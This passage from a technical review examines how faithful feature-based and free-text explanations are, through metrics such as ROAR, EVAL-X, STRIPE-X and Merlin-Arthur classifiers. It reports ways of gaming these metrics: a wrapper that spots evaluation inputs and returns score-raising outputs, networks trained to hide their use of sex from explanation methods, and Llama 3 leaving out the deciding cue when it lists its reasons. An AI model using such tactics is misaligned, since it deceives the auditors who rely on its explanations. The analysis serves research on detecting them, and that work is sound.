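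### A dispute about what ROAR assumes

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argued that ROAR was unfair to the methods it had ranked no better than chance. ROAR is based on the assumption that removing the features a good explanation highlights will remove nearly all information about the label. But a trained model may not use every informative feature, and an explanation of that model need not include the features it doesn't use.

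They particularly blame what they call the sign issue. Many methods give a feature a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with large negative scores stay in the image, and a retrained network can learn from them. Such features may even belong to the object. For example, suppose two classes would have equal raw scores without a certain feature, which adds 1 to the predicted class's score and 2 to the other's. The feature lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.50 to 0.27, although it is evidence for both classes.

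Cai and colleagues propose removing features by the size of their scores regardless of sign, or keeping the highest-scoring features and retraining on those. One variant fine-tunes only the last layer of the original network. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster, and it stays closer to the model being examined. When they removed 90% of the features on three small image datasets, all three gradient methods again scored worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients consistently ranked first in the tests that keep features.

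They take this ranking as evidence for the new tests because it matches the theoretical case for integrated gradients. That is partly circular, since a test of explanation methods should be able to overturn such expectations. The new tests did so once, on the vision transformer SwinT, where integrated gradients scored 3.3 and a version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30.1. The sign issue is a convincing reason to distrust ROAR's poor ratings of these methods. However, the full-retraining version keeps features and retrains, as FRESH does, so it gives the encoding selection the same perfect score.

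### EVAL-X

To withhold credit for encoding, an evaluator has to learn what the values predict without learning how the method chose them. This is the purpose of EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced along with REAL-X. EVAL-X is the independent predictor, trained on random subsets of features, that exposed L2X's code on MNIST. Puli and colleagues study the version based on log probabilities:

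EVAL-X = E[log p(Y | x_v)]

The score is the negative of the loss from the values alone, so higher is better. In the three-feature model, the encoding selection scores −0.441, always selecting a scores −0.611, and always selecting c scores −0.693. Selecting c together with the bit it points to scores −0.325, the maximum.

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score like this. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation achieves the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding explanation.

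EVAL-X meets the weak standard. The best possible score is −H(Y|X), which an explanation can always reach by showing the whole input. Any other explanation falls short of it by

E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_v))]

The shortfall is zero only if, for essentially every input, the selected values predict the label exactly as well as the whole input does. Nothing else about the input can then improve the prediction. This includes the method's choice of features, which is a function of the input, so the explanation does not encode.

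EVAL-X fails the strong standard because the encoding selection scores higher than both "always a" and "always c". Puli and colleagues prove that no selection of a single feature scores above −0.441 in this model. So a user who allows only one feature and looks for the highest EVAL-X score can end up with an encoding explanation. The weak guarantee applies only to explanations that preserve all of the model's information, which short explanations of photographs or long texts rarely do.

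### ENCODE-METER and STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues therefore measure encoding separately. Their ENCODE-METER is the mutual information between the label and the event that the method selects v, given the values of the features in v, averaged over the explanations the method produces:

ENCODE-METER = E[I(E_v;Y | x_v)]

The mutual information is zero if and only if the method does not encode. For the encoding selection, the uncertainty about Y given only the explanation "a = 1" is 0.611. Also knowing whether the method selects a lowers the uncertainty to 0.325 when it does and raises it to 0.693 when it doesn't. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.509 and the mutual information is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. By symmetry, every other explanation gives the same result.

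STRIPE-X subtracts this quantity from the EVAL-X score, with a weight α that the user chooses:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

| Selection | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X, α = 2 | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 (encodes) | −0.441 | 0.102 | −0.645 | −2.476 |
| always a, or always b | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
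| always c | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The encoding selection falls below "always a" once α exceeds about 1.7, but below all three constant one-bit selections only once α exceeds about 2.5.

The proof that a large enough α always works compares two bounds. An explanation that does not encode has an EVAL-X score of −H(Y | explanation), which is at least −H(Y), because an explanation cannot increase uncertainty on average. An explanation that encodes has an EVAL-X score of at most −H(Y|X). The difference between the bounds is I(X;Y), so a penalty larger than I(X;Y) pushes the encoding explanation below every explanation that doesn't encode. This happens whenever

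α > I(X;Y) / ENCODE-METER

In the three-feature model the bound is 0.368/0.102, or about 3.6, somewhat more than necessary.

Puli and colleagues conclude that STRIPE-X is a strong detector, but the required α depends on how much the explanation encodes, so no single α works for all explanations. Suppose a method uses some irrelevant features to decide which inputs get the encoding selection. It uses that selection on one input in a thousand and selects a on all the others. Its ENCODE-METER is about 0.00004, and at α = 20 its STRIPE-X score is −0.612, higher than the −0.693 for "always c". STRIPE-X with α fixed at 20 therefore does not meet the strong standard. The ranking still seems sensible, since this method's explanations are almost always honest and "always c" is useless to a reader.

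The strong standard may be too strict, because it requires an empty explanation to rank above any explanation that encodes, even one that shows the right feature and omits only why that feature was relevant.

The first half of the proof shows that no explanation without encoding can score below −H(Y), whatever the value of α. So a STRIPE-X score below −H(Y) proves that an explanation encodes, provided the estimates are accurate. An explanation that scores above −H(Y) may still encode.

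### Cats, dogs and a coloured patch

The experiment with animal pictures described earlier shows how these scores behave when neural networks estimate them. Each image contained an upper and a lower picture of a cat or dog, and a colour determined which of the two decided the label. Puli and colleagues trained the networks on 8,000 images, tested on another 10,000, and set α to 20.

They scored five explanations. The optimal one shows the colour and the animal that determines the label, and the fixed one always shows the lower animal. Neither encodes. The other three show one patch each and encode by position, by prediction, or by leaving out the control feature (marginal encoding). Higher is better in every column:

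| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the three encoding explanations the same score as the optimal one. EVAL-X ranks the optimal explanation first but ranks the same two encoding explanations above the fixed one. STRIPE-X ranks the optimal and fixed explanations, neither of which encodes, above all three that do. Only the encoding explanations score below −H(Y), which is −0.69.

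The last row also gives the scores of REAL-X, whose one-patch selections were the marginal encoding. REAL-X fails this way because it trains its selector to maximise the quantity that EVAL-X measures, so EVAL-X is not an independent check on REAL-X. STRIPE-X did flag the encoding.

The estimates were also rough. The colour and the right animal fully determine the label, so an evaluator that recognised every animal would give the optimal explanation an EVAL-X score of 0 instead of −0.34. With such an evaluator, the ENCODE-METER for marginal encoding would be 0.216. Dividing the difference between the two scores in the last row by 20 gives an estimate of only 0.023. In theory any α above about 1.9 would have exposed this encoding, but with these estimates it took an α of about 12.

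### Gaming the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to get high EVAL-X scores with explanations that encode the prediction. They had a classifier predict whether a film review was positive or negative, then selected the words in the review most typical of the predicted class, based on word counts in the training data. The selection used no other information from the classifier. With 10 words per review, the EVAL-X evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. With 100 words, the evaluator was right 92.4% of the time.

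A second approach queried the evaluator directly and picked any single word that led it to the predicted label, so the evaluator's accuracy equals the classifier's by construction.

These results do not contradict the proof that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, because the proof covers only explanations with the best possible score, and 83.7% is well short of 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues also used their own threshold for detection, counting an explanation as undetected if accuracy fell by no more than 10%.

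They also measured accuracy and a ranking measure (AUROC), as the original EVAL-X paper did, but the proof is about log probabilities. In the three-feature model, when the evaluator is given the encoding selection, it assigns the displayed value a probability of 0.7 and predicts it as the label, which is right 90% of the time. The best accuracy possible with the whole input is also 90%, so the encoding explanation ties for first place. Its log loss is worse than the whole input's, however, because the evaluator assigns 0.7 when the correct probability is 0.9. In simulations, Puli and colleagues also found that several encoding explanations matched the best accuracy and AUROC.

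Finally, the proof assumes that the evaluator knows the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover choosing a word because a particular evaluator responds to it, which exploits that evaluator's mistakes.

Part of the 83.7% also comes from real evidence, since words typical of negative reviews do predict that a review is negative. But the classifier may not have relied on those ten words, so a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful, even when nobody has tried to inflate the score.

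Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have a different weakness. They run the explained model itself on partial inputs, so the model can be altered to raise the scores. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a classifier in a program that detects whether an input is a full review, an explanation, or a review with the explanation removed. The program returns the original output for full reviews and whatever output improves the score for the others. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or explanation. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words had a higher sum of the two scores than any method had without it. The wrapper doesn't work against EVAL-X, which trains its own evaluator on labels for complete inputs.

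### Estimating the scores in practice

An auditor who wants to use these scores on a trained model could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a large set of real inputs and draw a label for each from its output probabilities. Set some inputs aside for testing.
2. Run the explanation method on every input and record its selections.
3. Train an evaluator to predict the label from subsets of features, with a special mask value for the rest. The subsets can come from the list of recorded selections, but the auditor has to pair them with inputs at random, so that the choice of subset says nothing about the input.
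4. On the test inputs, average the log probability that the evaluator gives the label from the selected values. This is the EVAL-X score.
5. Train a second classifier to predict whether the method selects a given set v from the values of the features in v. Give it the label half of the time and a blank the other half.
6. For each test explanation, draw labels from the evaluator and compute the KL divergence between the second classifier's predictions with the label and without it. The average is the ENCODE-METER.

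Step 6 works because the mutual information equals this average divergence. In the three-feature model, given a = 1, the method selects a with probability 0.5. Learning that Y = 1 raises this to 0.643, and learning that Y = 0 lowers it to 0.167. The divergences are 0.041 and 0.243, which average 0.102, as before, when weighted by the label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Puli and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the second classifier with a generative model. This version generates complete inputs that match the selected values and a given label, then runs the explanation method on them to measure how often it makes the same selection. This avoids training a new classifier for every explanation method, but the result depends on the quality of the generator.

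The evaluator is the first weak point. Its errors can only lower the score of a fixed selection, but a method that adapts its selection can use them to raise its score. Puli and colleagues give an example in which two features determine the label and two others are pure noise. Suppose a faulty evaluator always predicts 1 from the first noise feature and 0 from the second. A method that selects the first noise feature when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score, even though it shows only noise.

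Errors are likely if the evaluator trains on subsets unlike the ones it scores. The original EVAL-X keeps each feature with probability one half, so on MNIST it trains on about 392 of the 784 pixels at a time and practically never on a single pixel. It was therefore extrapolating when it scored L2X's one-pixel explanations, though the result was plausible. Step 3 uses the method's own selections to avoid this. The score still reflects only the information that one type of predictor can extract from the selected values (their conditional V-entropy), which may be less than the values contain.

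A large α magnifies errors in the ENCODE-METER. The optimal explanation of the animal pictures does not encode, but an ENCODE-METER error of 0.002, multiplied by an α of 20, put its STRIPE-X score 0.04 below its EVAL-X score. A small α would not have ruled out the marginal encoding. The value of 20 worked in the experiments by Puli and colleagues, who knew which explanations encoded, but it has no other justification. It seems better to report EVAL-X and the ENCODE-METER separately. An auditor can also compute the ENCODE-METER for a method that chooses among the same selections at random. The true value for that method is zero, so the estimate indicates how large an error to expect.

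Rare selections are a harder problem. There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to select 10 words from 200, so most selections occur at most once and the second classifier has nothing to learn from. When Puli and colleagues scored word selections made by the language model Llama 3, they used only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of 10,000 reviews. An auditor who scores only the common selections learns nothing about the unusual explanations.

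Even with perfect estimates, the ENCODE-METER can also miss encoding that is spread over many selections, because it evaluates one selection at a time. For example, a method could choose among 2,000 irrelevant features, selecting one of the first thousand at random if the label is 1 and one of the second thousand if it is 0. The selection then fully reveals the label. But the method selects any one feature so rarely that learning whether it was selected provides only 0.0003 nats of information about the label on average. At α = 20, the STRIPE-X score is −0.700, which is below the threshold of −0.693 by a difference well within the error of any real estimate.

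The gap between the two losses at the start of this section avoids this problem. An auditor can train one predictor on the method's actual selections, as FRESH does, and subtract its log loss from the EVAL-X evaluator's. In the example with 2,000 features, the first predictor can learn which half of the features goes with which label, so its loss approaches zero, while the evaluator's stays at 0.693. The comparison of 96.0% with 11.4% for L2X was the same check, using accuracy instead of log loss. Both losses are still estimates, and their difference can be too high or too low, so a small gap is weak evidence.

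## Bounding conditional entropy with an adversarial feature selector

The scores in the last section rely on an evaluator's estimates, whose errors are hard to measure. In 2024, Wäldchen and colleagues proposed a classifier that does not need these estimates. Its explanations come with an upper limit on the conditional entropy, which depends on two error rates measurable on test data. However, the limit also depends on two quantities that are usually impossible to measure, and the method trains a new classifier instead of examining an existing one.

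Entropies in this section are in bits again.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The Merlin-Arthur classifier takes its name from complexity theory, where Merlin is a prover who tries to convince Arthur, a sceptical verifier. This version has three players, each of which can be a neural network:

- Merlin receives the whole input and selects features that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
- Morgana also receives the whole input, but selects features that should lead Arthur to the wrong class.
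- Arthur receives only the selected features, without knowing who selected them, and either names a class or answers "Don't know".

The theory covers two-class problems and assumes that every input has exactly one correct class. A "feature" can be a group of pixels, such as a patch of sea.

Morgana is there to prevent the encoding problem, in which Merlin and Arthur use the choice of feature to signal the class. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could send the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Arthur would learn this rule and classify perfectly, although neither feature carries any information about the class.

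Morgana can exploit the rule by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Training penalises Arthur for this mistake but not for abstaining, so he learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. He can't tell whether Merlin or Morgana sent a feature, so Merlin's rule stops working too. Merlin then has to send something that Morgana cannot find in a photograph of the other class, such as the boat itself.

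The game also discourages leaving out a control feature. In the three-feature model, let the class be whichever label is more likely, so that each input has only one. If Merlin sends a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, Arthur can answer with the value he receives and always be right. But on the input (1, 0, 1), Morgana can send b = 0, and Arthur answers 0 instead of 1. This attack works whenever a and b differ, which is half the time. If Merlin also sends c, Arthur can insist on seeing c together with the bit it points to, so Merlin always succeeds and Morgana never does.

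For the bound to hold, Arthur has to judge each selection separately. In the debate format that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge sees both sides at once. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a data set where seeing both selections would let Merlin and Arthur cheat. Each input is a pair of numbers, each of which also appears in one input of the other class, so neither number is informative alone. Merlin always sends the smaller number. If Morgana sends the larger one, Arthur has the whole input, and if she sends the same number as Merlin, Arthur can work out the other from Merlin's rule.

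### From precision to conditional entropy

Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the correct class when Merlin selects the features. Soundness is the probability that Arthur does not name the wrong class when Morgana selects them. Each is measured on the class where it is lowest, and the corresponding error rates are ε_c and ε_s. Neither is enough alone. For example, an Arthur that always abstains has perfect soundness but zero completeness.

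In Wäldchen and colleagues' algorithm, Merlin and Morgana receive the correct class along with the input. Completeness therefore measures how reliably Merlin can convince Arthur of that class. Merlin and Arthur's accuracy on a new input of unknown class may differ.

The quantity to be guaranteed is the average precision of Merlin's explanations, that is, how often another real input with the same selected features has the same class. If M(y) is Merlin's explanation of the input y, and c(y) is the class of y, the average precision is

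Pr(M) = E_y[P_x(c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y))]

An explanation with precision p leaves an uncertainty about the class of

H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This function, the binary entropy, is concave, so its average over many explanations is at most its value at their average precision:

E[H_b(p)] ≤ H_b(E[p]) = H_b(Pr(M))

The left side is the conditional entropy of the class given Merlin's features. Subtracting it from H(class) gives the mutual information, which is therefore at least

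H(class) − H_b(Pr(M))

With two equally common classes, H(class) is 1 bit. An average precision of 0.9 leaves at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the features carry at least 0.531 bits of information about the class.

Precision counts every input that contains the selected values, whether or not Merlin would select them there, so Merlin can't raise it by encoding the class in its choice of features. In the three-feature model, the selection that omits c has a precision of 0.75 on every input, which corresponds to 0.189 bits of information. Adding c raises the precision to 1 and the information to 1 bit.

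The bound can be well below the true value. If Merlin always selects a, the precision is 0.75 for three quarters of the inputs and 0.25 for the rest. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is 0.811 bits, so the features carry 0.189 bits. But the average precision is only 0.625, which guarantees 0.046 bits.

A high average also says little about any one explanation. Wäldchen and colleagues show that an explanation has a precision of at least 1 − δ with probability at least

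1 − (1 − Pr(M))/δ

If the average precision is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, this probability is 0.5, so up to half of the explanations could have a precision below 0.8. If the average precision is 0.99, at least nine in ten explanations have a precision of 0.9 or more.

### A perfect adversary, and some fish

The first theorem derives precision from completeness and soundness. It assumes that Merlin may use any strategy, that Arthur plays the best response to it, and that Morgana is perfect. Let ε be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the correct class or Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. Then there is a subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data on which Merlin's features have a precision of 1 and the conditional entropy is 0.

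The proof is by contradiction. Suppose we remove every input on which Arthur fails, and two of the remaining inputs, x and y, belong to different classes even though x contains Merlin's explanation of y. Arthur names the class of y when he sees this explanation, so Morgana could fool him by sending the same features from x. But then x would already have been removed.

The precision on the whole data set can be lower than 1 − ε, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with 14 images of fish and fruit. The first class contains six images with a different fish in each, and one image with six fruits. The second contains six images with one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish.

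Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever the image contains one, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only on the two crowded images, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. But each individual fish appears in exactly two images, one from each class, so its presence gives no information about the class. The precision is 0.5 and the conditional entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Without the two crowded images, every fish identifies its class perfectly, as the theorem guarantees.

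With 99 kinds each of fish and fruit, the failure rate falls to 1% but the precision is still 0.5. A system can therefore have 99% completeness and 99% soundness while its explanations contain no information about the class.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

The fish are a problem because they are spread over six images in one class and concentrated in a single image in the other. Merlin can use them to convince Arthur on six images, but Morgana can use them on only one. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number, κ.

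Take a set of features F, such as all the fish, and consider only inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature z in F and a class l, compute the ratio

κ_l(z, F) = P(x contains z | other class) / P(x contains z | class l)

In the first class, a given fish appears in one of the six images with fish, while in the second class it appears in the only image with fish, so the ratio is 1/(1/6) = 6. Each input's score is the largest ratio among its features, and κ is the average score over the inputs in class l that contain a feature from F, maximized over the choice of l and F. In the fish and fruit example, κ is 6.

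The second theorem includes κ and allows all three players to make mistakes. Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's enters as a number α. Consider the inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for some class. Then α is the rate at which Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which Merlin does when it is right, again for the worse class. If B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, the theorem states that

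Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

The proof uses the set of features that Merlin uses successfully for a class. Completeness ensures that these features cover most inputs in that class, and soundness, adjusted for Morgana's strength, ensures that they cover few inputs in the other class. As a group, they therefore indicate the class well. κ limits how much less informative the individual features can be than the group.

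With completeness and soundness both at 90% and equally common classes, the guarantee depends heavily on κ/α:

| κ/α | Guaranteed average precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.278 bits |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.142 bits |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.066 bits |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

For the 14 images, the correct κ of 6 gives a guaranteed precision of 0.36, which is valid but too low to be useful. Assuming a κ of 1 would give 0.71, well above the actual 0.5. With 99 kinds of fish and fruit, the same assumption would falsely guarantee 0.86 bits of information when the true amount is zero.

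### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm whether a data set has a small κ, but they prove that κ is at most the number of different features an input can contain. This bound is roughly the number of pixels if the features are square patches of a fixed size. With 784 pixels and a completeness of 90%, guaranteeing a precision of 0.8 would then require a soundness error of about 0.01%. If Merlin can select any set of pixels, the bound grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

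Wäldchen and colleagues argue that a high κ is unlikely to matter in practice because Merlin and Arthur would have to learn a misleading strategy that also works on test data. They conjecture that finding such a strategy is computationally hard, which is plausible for accidental cheating but unproven.

The number α raises a similar problem. For tables with few features, Morgana can try every selection. The census records in the experiments below have 14 features in their original form, so there are fewer than 10,000 selections of up to seven. For images, Morgana has to search heuristically, and a failed search doesn't prove that no misleading selection exists.

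Morgana's task is extremely hard in an example by Wäldchen and colleagues. Images in the first class have only k bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each has a partner in the second class that contains the same bright pixels among many others. Merlin sends the k pixels for the first class and k + 1 arbitrary bright pixels for the second, and Arthur checks the sum or the count. To fool Arthur about an image in the second class, Morgana has to find k pixels with the right sum, a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. A realistic Morgana would usually fail, so measured soundness would be nearly perfect even though the k pixels are equally compatible with both classes.

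By comparison, sampling error is easy to handle. With 2,000 test inputs per class, adding 3.3 percentage points to each measured error rate is enough for 95% confidence. If both measured error rates are 10% and κ/α is 1, this correction reduces the guaranteed information from 0.278 to 0.164 bits. If real inputs are distributed differently from the test data, the error rates need a further correction.

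### The experiments on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, using only the digits 2 and 4 in one experiment and 6 and 9 in another. When few pixels were selected, they could estimate precision directly from other images with the same values at those pixels. They varied whether Merlin and Morgana were trained networks or optimisers that searched each image separately. They computed the bound assuming that κ was small and that Morgana was about as strong as Merlin.

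The guaranteed precision stayed below the measured precision in every setup, including when training was repeated ten times. The two were close for large selections, but the guaranteed precision dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. The bound was also too pessimistic when a trained Merlin faced a Morgana that could optimise directly on the test images.

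These results support the assumption about κ and α for two pairs of digits. But the direct estimates of precision are based on few images. One of Merlin's explanations of a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, but 13 out of 13 is consistent with a true precision of about 80%. The estimates are more reliable when averaged over many explanations, and the theorem concerns this average precision.

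A second experiment tested whether a discriminatory system could hide its reasons. The players were trained on balanced census data to accept only men. Merlin could send one feature per person and incurred a penalty for sending "sex". Without Morgana, a penalty of 3.5 was enough to make Merlin switch to a code, sending the education feature for men and the working-hours feature for women.

When they trained for a soundness of at least 90%, the same penalty no longer worked, and Merlin sent "sex" openly. A penalty of 10 made Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system had largely stopped discriminating. In contrast, they also trained ordinary networks to hide the role of sex from six standard explanation methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLift. These networks kept an accuracy above 98%, and the explanations no longer gave "sex" much prominence.

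This is good evidence that Morgana prevents arbitrary codes. But Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and relationship (such as "husband"), two features strongly correlated with sex. With these included, Merlin could hide "sex" and still reach a completeness of 71%, mostly by sending the relationship feature. The theorem allows this because relationship is informative about sex. An auditor still has to recognise which features are proxies for a protected characteristic.

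Features can also be informative only because the data are biased, such as water in photographs of boats. Wäldchen and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, showing roughly that Merlin's features are usually either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the test data. An odd explanation can therefore point to a problem with the data, but Morgana cannot fix it.

### More than two classes

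*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) extends the game to many classes and larger images. A pretrained network first turns each image into a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana select from this list instead of the pixels. For photographs, the concepts are words and phrases scored by CLIP, and each player selects 32 of them.

Switching from pixels to concepts greatly increased completeness. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it rose from 15% to 83%, slightly above the 81% accuracy of ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it rose from 35% to 67%, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. Soundness was above 96% in all four cases. The pixel results on CIFAR-100 show that Arthur can be hard to fool even when completeness is low.

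To apply the theorem to many classes, Turan and colleagues treat each class in turn as "this class or any other", which makes the guarantee much harder to use. With 100 equally common classes, there are only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a particular one, so the bound on the information is positive only if precision exceeds 99%. Even a completely uninformative explanation has a precision of 98%. Under the second theorem as stated above, guaranteed precision can never exceed completeness, so 83% completeness gives no positive bound on the information.

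Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They treat the theory as motivation for measuring completeness and soundness, not as something their experiments confirm.

They also tested whether the game helps with misleading correlations, by training on artificial scenes where, for example, grey cubes accompanied one class, and testing on scenes without that pattern. When every training scene in the three-class version contained the pattern, accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points on the new scenes, compared with 3.7 for a similar concept-based network trained without the game. When 5% of the training scenes lacked the pattern, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, compared with 2.3. The game therefore seems to help a classifier learn from counterexamples, but it cannot make up for their absence.

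### Language models that answer from documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters. An algorithm, rather than networks, selects the text for Merlin and Morgana. It hides each sentence in turn by blocking Arthur's attention to it, and records how the probability of the correct answer changes. Merlin then hides sentences whose removal helps Arthur, while Morgana hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer more likely. Each hides about 60% of the text.

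Training Arthur on both kinds of altered text reduced wrong answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one passage. Soundness was 90–92% for the three models tested, compared with 24–28% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the unaltered documents was also 2 or 3 points higher. On TriviaQA, however, soundness was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning for two of the models and the same for the third.

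These measurements are useful whether or not one accepts the theorem. Deiseroth and colleagues also convert them into bits, which is less convincing. They count each answer as correct or incorrect and include only questions that the model answers correctly from the full document. The resulting score, meant to be the guaranteed share of 1 bit, was between 0.29 and 0.62 after training with the game.

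Their formula is the second theorem with κ, α and B all equal to 1, although they mark it as approximate. As in the fish example, a κ above 1 can make such a guarantee false. It is also unclear which two classes the 1 bit distinguishes, because every question has a correct answer and all other answers count as the second class.

The reported scores do not always follow from the formula either. Before training, the smallest model had a completeness of 98% and a soundness of 89% on SQuAD, another set of questions. The formula gives these values a score of 0.47, but the published table gives 0. Deiseroth and colleagues may have averaged the results differently.

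Parcalabescu's article for the company Aleph Alpha, which shares the paper's title, *Bounding Hallucinations*, says that using an approximate method to select sentences only makes the bound more conservative. This is true for Merlin, since a better Merlin would raise completeness, but not for Morgana, since a better Morgana would fool Arthur more often and lower the score. The article improves on the paper by counting an answer to Morgana's text as sound only if the model abstains. Under the paper's definition, a model that remembers the correct answer from its training also counts as sound, even though it did not get the answer from the document.

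### Explaining a model that already exists

Suppose a hospital already uses a network to predict pneumonia and wants to know why the network flagged a patient. Training a Merlin-Arthur classifier on the hospital's records would explain the data rather than the network, because the network would not be part of the game.

Putting the network in Arthur's place would not work well. Most classifiers have no way to abstain and have never been trained on partial inputs, so Morgana could probably fool the network often, and the low soundness would make the guarantee useless. Training the network to resist Morgana would turn it into a different model.

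A better option is to train a new Merlin and Arthur on the classes that the network predicts, so that each input has exactly one class, as the theorem requires. If κ and α are close to 1, high completeness and soundness then guarantee that Merlin's features are informative about the network's output on real inputs. But they don't show that the network uses those features, since Merlin could send a patient's weight in pounds when the network reads it in kilograms.

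The case for faithfulness is stronger when the Merlin-Arthur classifier itself makes the decisions, because Arthur provably receives only the selected features. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such two-part systems still applies, because the explanation does not show how Merlin chose the features. High soundness limits deception, since Merlin can't rely on a code that Morgana could exploit.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial systems, such as those used in hiring. An auditor would treat the system's past decisions as the correct classes and attack Arthur with their own Morgana. This works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as powerful as the company's Merlin. A company with much more computing power could use features that its Merlin finds easily but the auditor's Morgana does not, which would make the measured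 soundness too high.

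## Testing explanations written in words

Many systems now explain their outputs in sentences instead of highlighted features. For example, a language model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh might answer "refrigerator" and add that cold slows the growth of mould. The scores described so far cannot test this explanation because they work by keeping or removing selected features of the input, and the sentence about mould is not part of the input.

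A useful score has to credit an explanation for giving reasons, not for restating the answer. Measuring how well the text predicts the answer does not do this, because "the answer is refrigerator" would score perfectly without explaining anything.

### Asking a model to list what it used

In an intermediate case, a language model explains its answer by quoting words from the input. The quoted words form a selection, so the earlier scores still apply. In 2024, Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3 this way on artificial film reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. It ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the two adjectives, so the ending acted as a control feature. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its choice on.

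For over 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, a pattern called marginal encoding. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and the model listed only "hollow". When the ending contained an instruction to reverse the adjectives, the model listed only "resplendent". The STRIPE-X score, which penalises information given away by the selection, was −2.78, well below the −0.69 threshold for encoding.

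The change from "hollow" to "resplendent" is more convincing than the score because it requires no trained evaluator or choice of penalty. Only the ending had changed, so the ending must have influenced which word the model listed. However, the experiment used one model, one prompt and two sentence patterns. Puli and colleagues suggest that better prompts or further training might produce complete lists. Tests on models from 2025, described below, found that they differed greatly in how often they disclosed such an influence.

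### Information that a limited predictor can use

For explanations in free text, most scores use a version of entropy that depends on who is reading. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all the networks one can obtain by training a particular language model. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | B) = inf E[−log f(Y | B)], over all f in V

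The V-information that an explanation R provides about Y, for a reader who already has B, is the resulting fall in V-entropy:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

If V contains every possible function, these are the ordinary conditional entropy and mutual information. Restricting V matters because nearly all explanations would count as worthless under ordinary mutual information. A question with one correct answer determines that answer, so an explanation can't add information in Shannon's sense. The explanation can still help a reader who can't work out the answer alone.

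The three-feature model shows the difference. Let V be the set of logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Because the weights are fixed, they cannot express that c decides whether a or b matters. The best logistic regression gives a and b equal weight and ignores c. Its loss is 0.469 bits when a and b agree, which is the lowest possible, and 1 bit when they differ, because it can then only guess. Its average loss is 0.734 bits, compared with 0.469 for a predictor that can use c to choose between a and b.

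If we add an explanation that gives the value of the deciding bit, such as "the deciding bit is 1", logistic regression can use it directly, and its loss falls to 0.469 bits. The explanation therefore provides 0.266 bits of V-information, although its ordinary mutual information with Y, given the input, is zero. An explanation that just names the label, "the label is 1", reduces the loss to zero and provides 0.734 bits, so restating the answer scores almost three times as high on this measure as giving the reason for it.

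### REV: subtracting a restatement

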